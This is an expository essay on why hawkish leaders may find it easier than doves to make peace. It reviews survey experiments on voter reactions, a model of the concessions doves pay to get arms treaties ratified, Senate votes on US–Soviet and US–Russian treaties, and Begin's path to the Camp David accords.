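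Davies and Johns (2016), in *The domestic consequences of international over-cooperation*, used an experiment within a larger survey to compare policies rather than leaders. One kind of policy was an inducement, a benefit offered to another state in the hope of changing its behaviour. People generally preferred policies that succeeded, but they forgave a failed hawkish policy more readily than a failed inducement. Davies and Johns think this helps to explain why governments avoid inducements.

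Their finding fits Colaresi's evidence that leaders who cooperate and get nothing back are more likely to lose office. It also shows why a hawk might still hesitate to offer peace. Voters will punish him less than they would a dove if the offer fails, but they will be even more forgiving if he tries a hawkish policy and it fails.

Blair and Schwartz told all their respondents that China had reciprocated, so their experiment provides no evidence about failed overtures. After respondents learned this, the hawk's advantage fell from 12.8 points to 3.9. If no advantage remained, chance alone would produce a gap that large about nine times in a hundred, which is weaker evidence than researchers normally accept. Among respondents who had passed an attention check, the remaining gap was 7.2 points and much harder to attribute to chance.

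### Confidence in the policy or relief about the leader

Mattes and Weeks asked respondents what they thought of the hawk and his policy to learn why people preferred him. The answers supported both main theories. Respondents were more confident that conciliation was in the national interest when a hawk chose it, and they were more likely to see a conciliatory hawk as a moderate. Blair and Schwartz found the same two differences, as well as a difference in how much respondents trusted the president.

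People gave these answers after saying whether they approved of Richards, and someone who has just approved of a president will probably also praise his strategy and character. The experimenters randomly assigned only his reputation, not what people believed about him, so they can't be sure that those beliefs caused the approval.

The policy question is also rather broad. Blair and Schwartz asked whether Richards had chosen "the best strategy for dealing with China". A respondent could agree because she thought China would withdraw too, or because she thought the Arctic wasn't worth defending. Only the first reason matches Cukierman and Tommasi's theory, or at least the version in which voters worry that the rival will cheat.

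The hawk's advantage fell from 12.8 points to 3.9 once respondents learned that China had cooperated, and this may be better evidence. If they had preferred him only because his offer suggested that China would cooperate, the advantage should have disappeared. If they had preferred him because he had turned out to be a moderate, it should have changed little. About 70 per cent of it disappeared, which suggests that most of it came from uncertainty about the policy. The rest could reflect relief that the leader was a moderate, but it could also reflect doubts that China would keep cooperating, or people's tendency to stick to an answer they have just given.

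### Whether party is enough

Respondents in these experiments read a description of the president's views on war and peace. Most voters have only a vague impression of those views, and his party may be the main thing they know about him. Do they treat a Republican as a hawk and a Democrat as a dove?

Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, tested this with 2,500 respondents in October 2008. In their story, a foreign government masses troops on the border of a smaller neighbour. In some versions the American president stays out and the neighbour is overrun. In others he goes to war and 4,000 American soldiers die, either driving the invader out or failing to. The percentages who disapproved of the president were as follows:

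| President and respondents | Stayed out | Lost the war | Won the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican, all respondents | 46% | 53% | 31% |
| Democrat, all respondents | 48% | 34% | 23% |
| Republican, independents only | 23% | 63% | 28% |
| Democrat, independents only | 65% | 37% | 19% |

Among all respondents, the president's party made no detectable difference to approval if he stayed out of the war. Respondents' loyalty to their own party mattered far more. Among Democrats, 56 per cent approved of a Democratic president who stayed out, but only 17 per cent approved of a Republican who did the same.

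Independents behaved much more as the thesis predicts. They judged a Democrat who stayed out far more harshly than a Republican who did, with a 42-point gap in disapproval, and they judged a Republican who lost a war more harshly than a Democrat who did. But only 47 independents read a version in which the president stayed out. If half of them read about each party, the 42-point gap has a margin of error of about 26 points. Independents probably give a Republican more credit for avoiding a war, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

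The results for war are troubling because they give Democratic presidents a reason to fight. Among all respondents, 47 per cent approved of a Democrat who fought and lost, compared with 37 per cent for one who stayed out. Trager and Vavreck conclude that politicians do best by acting according to type in Congress and against type in the White House. They also worried that respondents in 2008 were really judging George W. Bush and the Iraq War. After Barack Obama's election they ran a smaller experiment with 664 students, in which the president was always a Democrat but had a reputation as either a hawk or a dove. The students reacted to the hawk much as the earlier respondents had to the Republican, and to the dove much as they had to the Democrat.

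Experiments on making peace with a rival have found less than those on staying out of somebody else's war. Blair and Schwartz detected no significant difference between Republicans and Democrats in either of their two experiments, and they report that Mattes and Weeks didn't either. In Mattes and Weeks's experiment, hawks had an advantage over doves of the same party, and the gap was larger among Democrats. A Democrat with a strong personal reputation as a hawk may therefore be better placed than a dovish Republican. However, the margin of error in Blair and Schwartz's larger experiment was around 8 points, so they could easily have missed a modest advantage for Republicans.

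Joshua Kertzer, Deborah Brooks and Stephen Brooks had already questioned whether voters hold strong enough stereotypes for party to work as a signal. In *Do Partisan Types Stop at the Water's Edge?* (2021), they found that Americans have weaker expectations about what each party stands for in foreign affairs than in domestic policy. The expectations vary by issue, and people do hold some, such as associating Republicans with higher defence spending and Democrats with arms control. A Republican who signed an arms control treaty might therefore surprise voters, while one who reopened an embassy might not.

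Voters can be just as unsure about individual politicians. Hillary Clinton had been a senator and secretary of state, and journalists had argued for years about how hawkish she was. Yet in a 2014 YouGov poll cited by Blair and Schwartz, about a third of Americans thought she was a hawk, a third thought she was a dove and a third didn't know. Scholars who scored members of Congress by their records rated her very slightly more hawkish than Obama and more dovish than John Kerry. If Clinton had offered peace to a rival as president, a third of the public would have thought it was out of character for her, and another third would have expected it.

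Few Americans call themselves hawks. In YouGov's *Hawk-Dove Experiment* (2026), which surveyed about 550 American adults in March, 6 per cent said they were completely hawks and 14 per cent said they were more hawk than dove. YouGov defined a hawk as someone who thinks the United States should use military force frequently, which would discourage most people from choosing the label. Even so, most of the voters a hawkish president needs to win over are not hawks.

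### Specific threats and support from the other party

A leader may have gained a hawkish reputation by making threats, and Trager and Vavreck's work suggests that those threats can be a handicap. In an earlier experiment, with 10,400 people in 2006, they varied what the president had said before the invasion of a smaller country. When he stayed out, 40 per cent approved if he had said that the United States would do so, 25 per cent if he had said it would "not tolerate" an invasion, and 16 per cent if he had promised that the military would protect the smaller country. His party made no difference to how much approval he lost by going back on his word.

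A hawk who has only criticised a rival in general terms is therefore better placed to make peace than one who has made a specific promise. This fits Crean's view that Nixon had little to take back. In 1971 he was not breaking a promise to attack Beijing or to refuse talks with it.

Trager and Vavreck also varied whether the opposition in Congress supported the president. Republican support added 9 points to approval of a Democrat who stayed out, while Democratic support added only 2 points to approval of a Republican who stayed out. Voters evidently paid more attention to a party that seemed to be speaking against its own inclinations. If the same is true of openings to a rival, Senator Edward Kennedy's statement of support in 1971 did little for Nixon's popularity, and a President Humphrey would have gained much more from a similar statement by Reagan.

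### Women who offer peace

Blair and Schwartz wanted to know whether voters also treat women as doves. In August 2021 they gave 892 Americans the Arctic story without describing President Richards as a hawk or a dove, and varied whether Richards was a man or a woman. Making peace raised disapproval of the woman by 11.6 points more than it raised disapproval of the man. This estimate is imprecise with a sample of that size, but it is nearly as large as the hawk's advantage in their other experiment. The gap fell to 1.7 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, once respondents knew that China had reciprocated.

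Blair and Schwartz explain the penalty by the same logic as the hawk's advantage. People assume that women are inclined towards peace, so they learn less about whether a policy is wise when a woman recommends it. Respondents were 11 points less likely to think the woman had chosen the best strategy, as this explanation predicts. But they were also 17 points less likely to think her competent, which looks more like ordinary prejudice. Blair and Schwartz also asked respondents how hawkish they thought the president was, and the penalty remained after adjusting for the answers. They conclude that respondents were not simply taking the women for doves and the men for hawks. But this result is awkward for their theory, because if women lose support by seeming dovish, adjusting for how dovish they seem should remove much of the penalty.

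When respondents also read that the president was a hawk or a dove, the overall penalty for women disappeared. A woman with a clear reputation as a hawk may therefore be able to make peace about as easily as a man. Blair and Schwartz still found a penalty of about 9 points for women from the opposing party. Republican respondents were the harshest towards women in the first experiment, but in this one Democrats were, penalising Republican women by 20 points more than Republican men. A pattern that changes this much between two similar experiments could be a chance result in a small subgroup.

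Schwartz and Blair argue in *Why More Female Leaders Won't Lead to More Peace* (2024) that this kind of discrimination often leads women in politics to govern as "iron ladies" and avoid making peace. Their experiments show a possible motive but can't show how often women in office act on it.

In a 2009 experiment with 80 students in Israel, Ifat Maoz similarly found that they thought a peace plan better for Israel's security when a man had proposed it than when a woman had. Blair and Schwartz point out that the students may have assumed that the women belonged to the Labor party and the men to Likud, its more hawkish rival, so they might have been judging the parties.

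### From an invented dispute to a real one

Everyone who reads about President Richards gets the same facts and hears no competing arguments. The Arctic scenario has no equivalent of William F. Buckley and his friends, allies of Nixon who objected to his opening to China. Trager and Vavreck acknowledge that the lack of a real political context limits how far their findings apply. In a real dispute, a hawk's opponents would say he was acting out of vanity or to win an election, and his disappointed allies would say the rival had fooled him. Voters would hear whichever version their favourite politicians and news channels preferred.

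The experimenters also tell respondents whether peace has worked, which real politicians argue about for years. Trump called the Iran nuclear deal a disaster when he withdrew from it in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its terms. Its supporters thought it was working, while its critics complained that its limits would expire and that it didn't cover missiles. If voters can't agree that a dove's deal has succeeded, she won't benefit from the smaller gap that Blair and Schwartz found after success.

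It is also hard to know what these percentages would mean in an election. Respondents judged Richards minutes after reading about him, and his handling of the Arctic was his only record in office. By election day, a real president's voters will have had months to forget the peace offer and will also judge him on other things, such as inflation. A large difference in approval could therefore become a very small difference in votes. But the difference could matter more than the average suggests if the few people who care most about the rival are the ones who give money and vote in primaries.

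Mattes and Weeks nevertheless applied their findings to Trump in 2018. They predicted that he would lose less support from a failed summit with Kim than Obama or Senator Bernie Sanders would have, and that he might gain from a successful one. The first prediction is reasonable, but nobody can check it, because neither Obama nor Sanders met Kim. Trump was also far more divisive than President Richards, and most Americans had made up their minds about him before he went to Singapore.

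Researchers can replace the invented dispute with a real one, as Kohama, Quek and Tago did in *Managing the Costs of Backing Down* (2024). They ran experiments in Japan about its continuing dispute with China, on which many respondents would already have had opinions. They studied what a leader loses by backing down, rather than whether a hawk can make peace more easily than a dove. A similar experiment on peace offers could show whether the hawk's advantage holds when people already distrust the rival and know which side their party is on.

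## What a dovish president pays to get a treaty approved

Voters seldom follow a treaty closely. In December 2010, shortly before the Senate voted on New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, 83 per cent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they had heard little or nothing about it. A president who wants a treaty approved has to persuade two-thirds of senators. Kreps and colleagues argue that a dove can often do this too, if she makes extra concessions that a hawk wouldn't have to make. They call these concessions the ratification premium.

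### A president, a senator and a specialist

Their model has three main players. The president negotiates an arms treaty and knows whether the rival will keep to it. The pivotal legislator, the senator whose vote would complete the two-thirds majority, doesn't know this. The endorser is a senator who specialises in defence and has the same information as the president. The rival either makes the cuts it promised (the good state of the world) or makes none (the bad state).

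All three weigh the money that the country saves against its strength relative to the rival:

payoff = (1 − *m*) + *γ* × *m* ÷ (*m* + *f*)

Here *m* is the share of American resources that goes to the military, and *f* is the rival's share. The first term is what remains for everything else. The fraction is the American portion of the two countries' combined military effort, which determines how much the United States gets of whatever they are competing for. A hawk cares more about how much it gets, so he has a higher *γ*.

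Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States spends 30 per cent of its resources on the military and the rival spends 20. The rival offers to go down to 18 if the United States goes down to 22. The Americans would save 8 points. Their portion of the combined effort would fall from 60 per cent to 55 if the rival complied, and to about 52 if it cheated. Compared with having no treaty, the results in points are:

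| Person | *γ* | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dovish president | 0.85 | +3.75 | +1.5 |
| Milder dove as president | 1.1 | +2.5 | −0.4 |
| Pivotal senator | 1.5 | +0.5 | −3.4 |
| Endorser | 2.1 | −2.5 | −8 |

The milder dove has no trouble being believed, even though she is more dovish than either senator. She wouldn't sign if she knew the rival would cheat, so her signature is good evidence that it won't. The dovish president would sign either way, because she wants to cut military spending whatever the rival does, and a treaty gives her an excuse. The pivotal senator therefore learns nothing from her signature. He has much more to lose than to gain, so he should want to be about 87 per cent sure that the rival won't cheat before he votes for the treaty.

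The specialist could reassure him, since everyone knows the specialist would never endorse a treaty that the rival was going to break. But this treaty goes too far for the specialist even if the rival complies. He would have endorsed an American cut of up to 6 points without getting anything for his endorsement, but the rival insists on 8.

If the Senate always approved the treaty without his endorsement, the president would submit unsafe treaties too. In one equilibrium that Kreps and colleagues derive, the Senate rejects unendorsed treaties often enough that she gains nothing on average by submitting an unsafe one. If she loses 1.5 points when a treaty is rejected, the Senate approves about half the time. A president with a safe treaty then gains only about 1.1 points on average, compared with 3.75 if approval were certain.

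### Why a bought endorsement still counts

The president can also compensate the specialist for his support, usually by promising more military spending on things the treaty doesn't cover. The other senators can see the deal, but his endorsement still convinces them because the compensation he requires depends on what he knows about the treaty. He needs 2.5 points if it is safe and 8 if it isn't. A president with a safe treaty can give him 2.5 and keep 1.25, slightly more than she could expect from gambling on the vote. She would never give him 8 for an unsafe treaty that was worth 1.5 to her. The other senators can therefore infer that the treaty is safe if he accepts the lower amount.

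In practice, the president's concession almost has to be military. A senator who backed an arms treaty in exchange for a new bridge in his state could hardly tell his colleagues that the deal would make the country safer. But a military concession partly undoes the treaty. If the rival's terms leave the president some choice, her best package contains the cuts that someone with views halfway between hers and the endorser's would have wanted. A more dovish president gets deeper cuts in her treaty but makes larger military concessions elsewhere, so a strong dove's total military effort can end up higher than a moderate dove's. Since voters are likelier to hear about the treaty than about the concession, she may keep her reputation as a dove while buying more weapons.

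The president has to offer more for an endorsement when a senator has a partisan reason to refuse. If the specialist belonged to the other party and gained 2 points from denying the president a success, he would want 4.5 points to endorse a safe treaty, which is more than it is worth to her. In the model, a partisan senator behaves exactly like a more hawkish senator with no partisan motive, so their votes would not show which was which.

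In the model, the rival doesn't react to the payment, but a real one might refuse to scrap missiles while the United States was promising to build new bombers. Kreps and colleagues reply that Moscow doesn't seem to have objected to the spending that Jimmy Carter and Barack Obama offered senators.

### Arms control votes since 1963

The table lists the major arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow, with the percentage of each party's voting senators in favour. The figures in the last two rows come from the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 108th Congress* (2003) and Congressional Digest's *Senate Ratifies New START Treaty* (2010).

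| Agreement | Signed | President's party | Senate vote | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | Democrat | 80–19 | 83% | 76% |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1967 | Democrat | 88–0 | 100% | 100% |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | Democrat | 83–15 | 88% | 80% |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 | Republican | 88–2 | 98% | 98% |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 | Republican | 88–2 | 96% | 100% |
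| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 1974 | Republican | 98–0 | 100% | 100% |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | 1976 | Republican | 98–0 | 100% | 100% |
| SALT II | 1979 | Democrat | No vote | – | – |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1987 | Republican | 93–5 | 98% | 91% |
| Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty | 1990 | Republican | 90–4 | 100% | 90% |
| START I | 1991 | Republican | 93–6 | 98% | 88% |
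| START II | 1993 | Republican | 87–4 | 100% | 91% |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 1996 | Democrat | 48–51 | 100% | 7% |
| Moscow Treaty | 2002 | Republican | 95–0 | 100% | 100% |
| New START | 2010 | Democrat | 71–26 | 100% | 33% |

The Senate approved all nine agreements that Republicans signed and four of the six that Democrats signed. With so few cases, both failures would be Democratic by chance about one time in seven. The margins differ more clearly. Every agreement a Republican signed got at least 87 votes, while only one signed by a Democrat got more than 83.

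A Republican president's signature didn't guarantee quick approval. The two testing treaties of the 1970s didn't get a vote until 1990. Vote counts also don't show what each president gave up to win the votes, so Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of treaties in detail.

### Nixon's SALT I and Carter's SALT II

In May 1972 Nixon signed two agreements with the Soviet Union in Moscow, known together as SALT I. One limited each country to two missile defence sites. The other restricted the building of new long-range missiles for five years. It left the Soviet Union with more missiles than the United States, although the American ones were better.

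Nixon didn't count on the hawks' trust, though he had boasted of it a year earlier. Just before the summit he told Kissinger that talking to them was the "priority assignment". The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, wanted money for the new Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber, and Nixon agreed. Kissinger later said the administration had been "determined to do" this anyway, and Nixon had asked for extra Trident money before the agreements were finished. Haig thought the Republican right would cause trouble but had "nowhere else to go". Time gave the same explanation for the right's weakness over China.

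Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democratic senator, objected to the Soviet lead in numbers. Nixon satisfied him by backing an amendment that called for equality in the next treaty. Nixon gave up very little by doing this, because a later president would have to deal with the next treaty.

Jimmy Carter was a dovish president. He had called for the elimination of all nuclear weapons in his inaugural address and then cancelled the B-1 bomber. In June 1979 he signed SALT II, which was broader than SALT I and put more limits on the quality of weapons. The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty, but Carter still needed a hawkish senator to vouch for it. Senator Henry Jackson compared it to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, wanted to run for president and came out against the treaty the month it was signed.

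Carter's remaining hope was Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whom other senators trusted on military matters. Lawton Chiles of Florida told a reporter that SALT was so complicated that "it hurts your head", so most senators looked for somebody to follow. Nunn wanted the defence budget to grow by at least 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while Carter had asked for 3 per cent. Carter refused in July, partly gave way in October, and announced an increase of about 4 per cent on 12 December. Three senators had already warned him that building up other weapons would violate the spirit of the treaty.

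Nunn wanted still more, and less than two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Carter gave up on the treaty, and the Senate never voted on it. He had announced his concession before he got anything for it, but in the model the president makes the concession only if the treaty passes.

Nunn doesn't quite fit the model in another way. Kreps and colleagues place senators on a left-right scale based on all their votes, and Nunn comes out slightly to the left of the pivotal senator. An endorser in that position should support a safe treaty without getting anything in return. Nunn was probably more hawkish on defence than his overall record suggests. If so, the scale is a poor measure of who is a hawk.

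### The Moscow Treaty and New START

George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the Moscow Treaty in May 2002, after five months of negotiations. Each country agreed to reduce its deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 within ten years. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs and John Warner, a senior Republican on the Armed Services Committee, endorsed it. John Kerry, a Democrat, called it "as flimsy a treaty" as the Senate had ever considered, because it included so little verification. His amendment to strengthen it failed by 50 votes to 45, after Joseph Biden joined the Republican Richard Lugar in opposing any changes.

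The Senate unanimously approved the Moscow Treaty in March 2003. In his *Statement on Senate Ratification of the Moscow Treaty on Strategic Offensive Reductions*, Bush (2003) thanked Senators Lugar and Biden for negotiating its approval. He had not promised any new military spending in exchange. According to Arms Control Today's *Senate Endorses Nuclear Reductions Treaty; Duma Delays*, the senators asked for annual reports on how the treaty was being carried out and on American aid for securing Russia's weapons.

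Obama signed New START in April 2010. It lowered the limit to 1,550 warheads, but it counted each bomber as carrying only one warhead, so by some calculations its cuts were smaller than Bush's. His officials expected an easy vote but spent months trying to win over Jon Kyl of Arizona, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, who wanted more money for nuclear weapons.

In May Obama sent Congress a ten-year plan with $80 billion for the laboratories and factories that maintain warheads. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that it also included well over $100 billion for missiles, bombers and submarines. Republicans gained six Senate seats in November, and two weeks later Kyl said he didn't think the Senate could finish with the treaty that year. A Senate staffer told Arms Control Today that the treaty had just become more expensive. The day after Kyl's statement, the administration published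 a larger plan. The White House's *An Enduring Commitment to the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (2010) puts the new total at more than $85 billion, with $4.1 billion of the increase in the first five years.

Kyl voted against the treaty anyway (*START clears Senate on 71-26 vote*, Physics Today, 2010). Obama kept offering the spending plan and found another endorser, Republican Bob Corker of Tennessee. Secretaries of state who had served the previous five Republican presidents also supported him, and he assured the Senate in writing that the treaty wouldn't limit missile defence. Thirteen Republicans voted for it, four more than he needed.

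It is hard to say how much of the $85 billion was a premium, because that depends on what Obama would have spent without a treaty. He said the plan went beyond what he would have preferred. But he agreed the weapons complex needed modernising, and he had requested nearly 10 per cent more for it before he signed the treaty. The premium could be anything from the last $5 billion to most of the plan. The same problem arises with Nixon's submarines, which Kreps and colleagues hardly count as a payment because he wanted them.

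The Republicans didn't receive everything they had been promised. *New START and Nuclear Modernization Funding* (Reif, 2013) describes the ten-year plan as part of Obama's effort to win their votes. Reif found that three years later, both Obama's budget requests and the money Congress approved had fallen short of the plan. The Republican majority on the House Armed Services Committee responded by trying to block funds for carrying out the treaty. A senator who expects such a shortfall has good reason to ask for more at the start, or to vote against the next dovish president's treaty whatever is offered.

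### Other reasons why the Democrats struggled

A simpler explanation is that a Republican president can win votes from both parties. Most Democratic senators want arms control whoever signs the treaty, and party loyalty gives Republicans a reason to support their own president. At least 96 per cent of voting Democrats supported each agreement in the table that came from a Republican president. A Democratic president starts with the support of only his own party. Senators would vote this way even if they had never considered whether to trust the president's judgement of Moscow.

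There is some evidence that legislators distrusted Obama on arms control. Senator Jeff Sessions argued that a president who wanted a world without nuclear weapons couldn't negotiate effectively about them. Michael McFaul, who worked for Obama on Russia, told Kreps that Bush could say "trust us" to legislators, but that they doubted whether Obama had got the best deal. But a senator who opposed Obama for purely partisan reasons would have made the same complaint.

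Partisanship certainly became harsher. At least 76 per cent of Republican senators voted for each of the Democrats' treaties in the 1960s, but only 7 per cent voted for the test ban in 1999 and 33 per cent for New START. Kennedy and Johnson weren't known as doves as Obama was, so distrust of doves may explain part of the fall, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Greater polarisation also raises the premium in the model, and gives Democrats a reason to seek agreements that don't need the Senate's approval.

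Differences between the treaties may also have made New START harder to pass. The Moscow Treaty did not require either country to destroy weapons or accept special monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Senate Approves U.S.-Russian Treaty to Cut Some Nuclear Weapons*, so hawks had little to object to. Bush relied on inspections under START I, which expired in December 2009. Obama had to negotiate a new system, which senators could then criticize. However, better inspections should have reassured anyone who was mainly worried about cheating.

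The Republican presidents also signed their treaties in better circumstances. Nixon signed SALT I when relations with Moscow were improving, and Bush signed his treaty when they were good, whereas Russia had invaded Georgia two years before New START. Kreps and colleagues cite the political scientist Dan Caldwell's judgement that the Senate would have approved Carter's treaty, SALT II, if it had voted in the second half of August 1979. By November the Foreign Relations Committee backed it by only 9 votes to 6, less than two-thirds. The treaty was already in trouble when the invasion of Afghanistan ended its chances. Some of that trouble came from a dispute over Soviet troops in Cuba, which might have hurt a Republican president too.

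In both pairs, the Democrat made larger concessions to win approval, but he also faced a more suspicious Senate at a worse time and with a different treaty. The comparisons make the premium plausible but don't show how much of it was due to his being a dove.

### What Humphrey might have paid

Humphrey wouldn't have needed the Senate's approval to visit China, so no single senator could have demanded the extra concessions that Kreps and colleagues imagine him making. He would still have wanted prominent hawks to support him or at least keep quiet.

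The closest real example of such a concession is from 1979, when Congress made Carter promise defensive weapons to Taiwan after he recognised Beijing. Humphrey might have had to concede less, since a visit was a smaller step than recognition. But arms for Taiwan would have been an awkward concession. Moscow could tolerate a larger American defence budget, whereas Beijing was less willing to give way on Taiwan than on any other subject. A concession large enough to satisfy American hawks might have led Mao to cancel the invitation.

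### Hawks inside a dove's government

Saunders, who helped develop the ratification model, extended its reasoning to decisions about war in her 2024 book *The Insiders' Game*. At the book's launch (Brookings Institution, *The Insiders' Game*, 2024), she argued that presidents answer first to legislators, generals and senior officials, who can reward or punish them every day, and only later to voters. Democratic presidents fear looking weak, so they often bring hawks or Republicans into their governments and then have to listen to these appointees.

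She thinks hawkish presidents can win support with smaller concessions. In Democracy Paradox's *The Last Episode* (2024), she gives the example of Colin Powell, Bush's cautious secretary of state, who backed the invasion of Iraq after Bush agreed to go to the United Nations first, a concession that didn't stop the war. A Democrat who wanted a hawk like John Bolton to publicly oppose a war would have to give him far more. Democrats also tend to take office with ambitious domestic programmes, and may give hawks a small war or a few more troops to protect a health care bill.

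Malis (2024), in *Foreign Policy Appointments*, found that Democrats had held the presidency for 37 years since 1947 and that Republicans had run the Pentagon for nearly half of that time, while no Democrat had run it for a Republican president. Across 58 countries between 1963 and 2021, leaders of dovish parties had a defence minister from a hawkish party 24 per cent of the time, while leaders of hawkish parties had one from a dovish party 9 per cent of the time. Some of these appointments were part of coalition deals rather than the leader's free choice, but the pattern was similar in presidential systems.

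Malis argues that an independent minister might protest in public, so his silence reassures voters about a dove's decisions. The minister is useful in much the same way as the endorser in the Senate. A hawkish minister can also make a foreign rival more careful, because the leader may take his advice. But voters give a leader less credit for a sensible decision if they suspect the minister pushed her into it.

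Hawkish advisers seem to change policy. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* examines 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. The more hawks dominated the discussion, the more likely the president was to choose confrontation, even after accounting for his own leanings.

Saunders's cases are wars, but Carter tried something similar with SALT II. To please Senator Jackson, he let Edward Rowny, a general close to Jackson, represent the Joint Chiefs on the negotiating team. Rowny, a critic who now had an inside view of the negotiations, resigned on the eve of the signing, and Jackson opposed the treaty anyway.

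A dove can also refuse to make concessions, which Saunders calls the dove's choice. Biden wanted to leave Afghanistan, and she believes he chose Lloyd Austin as defence secretary over the better-known Michèle Flournoy because he trusted Austin to carry out the withdrawal. When Kabul fell in August 2021, Biden's popularity dropped, but few of his own officials turned on him and no troops stayed behind. He could accept the political damage because a president can withdraw troops on his own authority. A treaty would have required the votes of 67 senators, and at least some of them would have demanded concessions in return.

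## Begin, Sadat and the Camp David accords

In September 1978 Menachem Begin, the first prime minister from Israel's nationalist right, agreed to return the whole Sinai peninsula to Egypt and to remove the Israeli settlements there. Labor, the main party of the left, complained that he had conceded too much, but voted for the agreement. If a Labor prime minister had agreed to the same terms, Begin would have been leader of the opposition, and nothing in his career suggests that he would have voted for them.

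A hawk in office therefore has an advantage even if nobody trusts his judgement. He avoids the opposition he would have led against a dove making peace, and when his own supporters rebel, he can replace their votes with those of doves, who want peace whoever makes it. Republican presidents had the same advantage when nearly all Democratic senators voted for their arms treaties. The advantage is easier to see in Begin's case because so many of his own side deserted him.

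### Begin's years in opposition

Begin had commanded the Irgun, an underground militia that fought British rule in Palestine. After Israel became independent in 1948, he led the political right in eight elections and lost them all. He once joked in the Knesset, Israel's parliament, about how unlikely he was to win power.

Begin joined a government of national unity just before the war of June 1967, in which Israel captured Sinai, the West Bank, Gaza and the Golan Heights. He left in 1970 because the Labor prime minister, Golda Meir, had accepted an American peace initiative that implied giving some of this land back. His bloc, Gahal, voted against the initiative and lost 66 to 28, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Knesset Approves Government's Acceptance of U.S. Plan by 66-28 Vote*.

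Five years later another Labor prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, agreed to withdraw from part of Sinai in an interim deal with Egypt. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Rabin Tells Knesset Israel Signed Pact Because of Conviction* names Begin and Moshe Dayan, a former Labor defence minister, as the most vigorous opponents. Dayan thought Israel should have held out for a general settlement. The Knesset approved this deal too, so Labor could make at least limited concessions with Begin in opposition if it found enough votes among its own allies.

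When Begin finally won in May 1977, Time called him a "superhawk", and CIA analysts expected a "major shift" in Israeli policy, as Goldfien reports. Begin made Dayan his foreign minister. They had been the two loudest critics of Rabin's partial withdrawal, but they went on to negotiate a complete withdrawal.

### The road to Camp David

Egyptian president Anwar Sadat had sought an agreement since he took office in 1970. In September 1977 he sent a confidant, Hassan Touhami, to Morocco to meet Dayan in secret. Goldfien writes that after this meeting Sadat seemed, for the first time, to believe peace was within reach. Egyptians and Israelis later disagreed about whether Dayan had hinted that Israel would return all of Sinai. If Touhami did take home such a hint, it may have encouraged Sadat more than Begin's reputation did.

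There is some evidence that Sadat wanted a strong Israeli leader. Kissinger recalled him saying that an "affable" leader would not make peace, and in 1975 Sadat complained to the American ambassador that Israel had no leader who could guide the public. The complaint is the better evidence, because Sadat made it two years before Begin took office, when he had no reason to flatter him. But a strong leader need not be a hawk. Rabin was weak in 1975 partly because he had a narrow majority and a rival, Shimon Peres, in his own cabinet. In the autumn of 1977 Sadat asked the Romanian president, Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had recently met Begin, whether Begin wanted peace and was strong enough to make it. Ceaușescu said yes to both.

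Sadat flew to Jerusalem on 19 November 1977 and spoke to the Knesset the next day. No Arab head of state had publicly visited Israel before. Begin went to Egypt in December with a plan to return most of Sinai and give the Palestinians limited self-rule. He later told the Knesset that he had nearly walked out twice, once when Sadat asked for a complete withdrawal and once when Sadat raised the idea of a Palestinian state. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Knesset Approves Begin Plan by 64-8* reports that 40 members abstained, most of them from Labor. At this stage Labor did not block Begin's plan, but it did not support it either.

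The talks then stalled, and the American president, Jimmy Carter, invited both leaders to Camp David, his retreat in Maryland, where they stayed from 5 to 17 September 1978. They quarrelled so badly in the first few days that Carter kept them apart and carried American drafts from one to the other. The summit produced two documents, one setting out terms for a peace treaty between Egypt and Israel and the other dealing with the West Bank and Gaza.

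Israel's settlements in Sinai almost prevented an agreement. The Harvard Crimson's *Israeli Parliament Approves Camp David Peace Accords* counts 18 of them, with about 4,000 residents. According to Begin's speech to the Knesset, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Statement at the Close of the Debate on the Camp David Agreements* (1978), Carter twice asked Sadat to let the settlements stay. Sadat replied that the Egyptian people would not accept it and that he would be unable to go home. Begin's similar excuse was that the Knesset had approved a programme under which the settlements would remain, and "we are the servants of the Knesset and not its rulers".

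In Putnam's terms, each leader claimed that his win-set, the range of agreements he could get approved at home, was too small to include what the other demanded. Begin's claim was easier to believe because the Knesset could vote him out, although the Egyptian army could have removed Sadat.

Begin thought Israel would take all the blame if the talks failed over the settlements, so he offered to let the Knesset decide. Carter drafted a sentence saying that the Knesset would decide on withdrawing the settlers. Begin refused to sign it because it hinted at the answer, and the final wording said only that the Knesset would decide the issue. Ariel Sharon, the minister in charge of settlement, had meanwhile told Begin by telephone that Israel could safely give the settlements up. Sharon was a celebrated general and more hawkish than most of the cabinet, so his support gave Begin much the same kind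 of endorsement that American presidents seek from defence specialists in the Senate.

### Who would vote to remove the settlements

Begin planned two votes, one on the accords and one on the settlements. He promised that Knesset members could follow their consciences in both, and according to the Begin Center's *Camp David Accords* (1978), he considered staying out of the debate to avoid influencing anyone. When he got home, newspapers were accusing him of keeping the peace for himself and leaving the dirty work to the Knesset, above all to the opposition. He told members he was stunned and combined the two questions in a single motion.

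Begin may have been sincere. Three of the settlements belonged to Beitar, the youth movement he had joined at 16, and he said his heart ached for them. But his original plan would still have let him be remembered as the man who made peace while Labor supplied the votes to remove the settlers.

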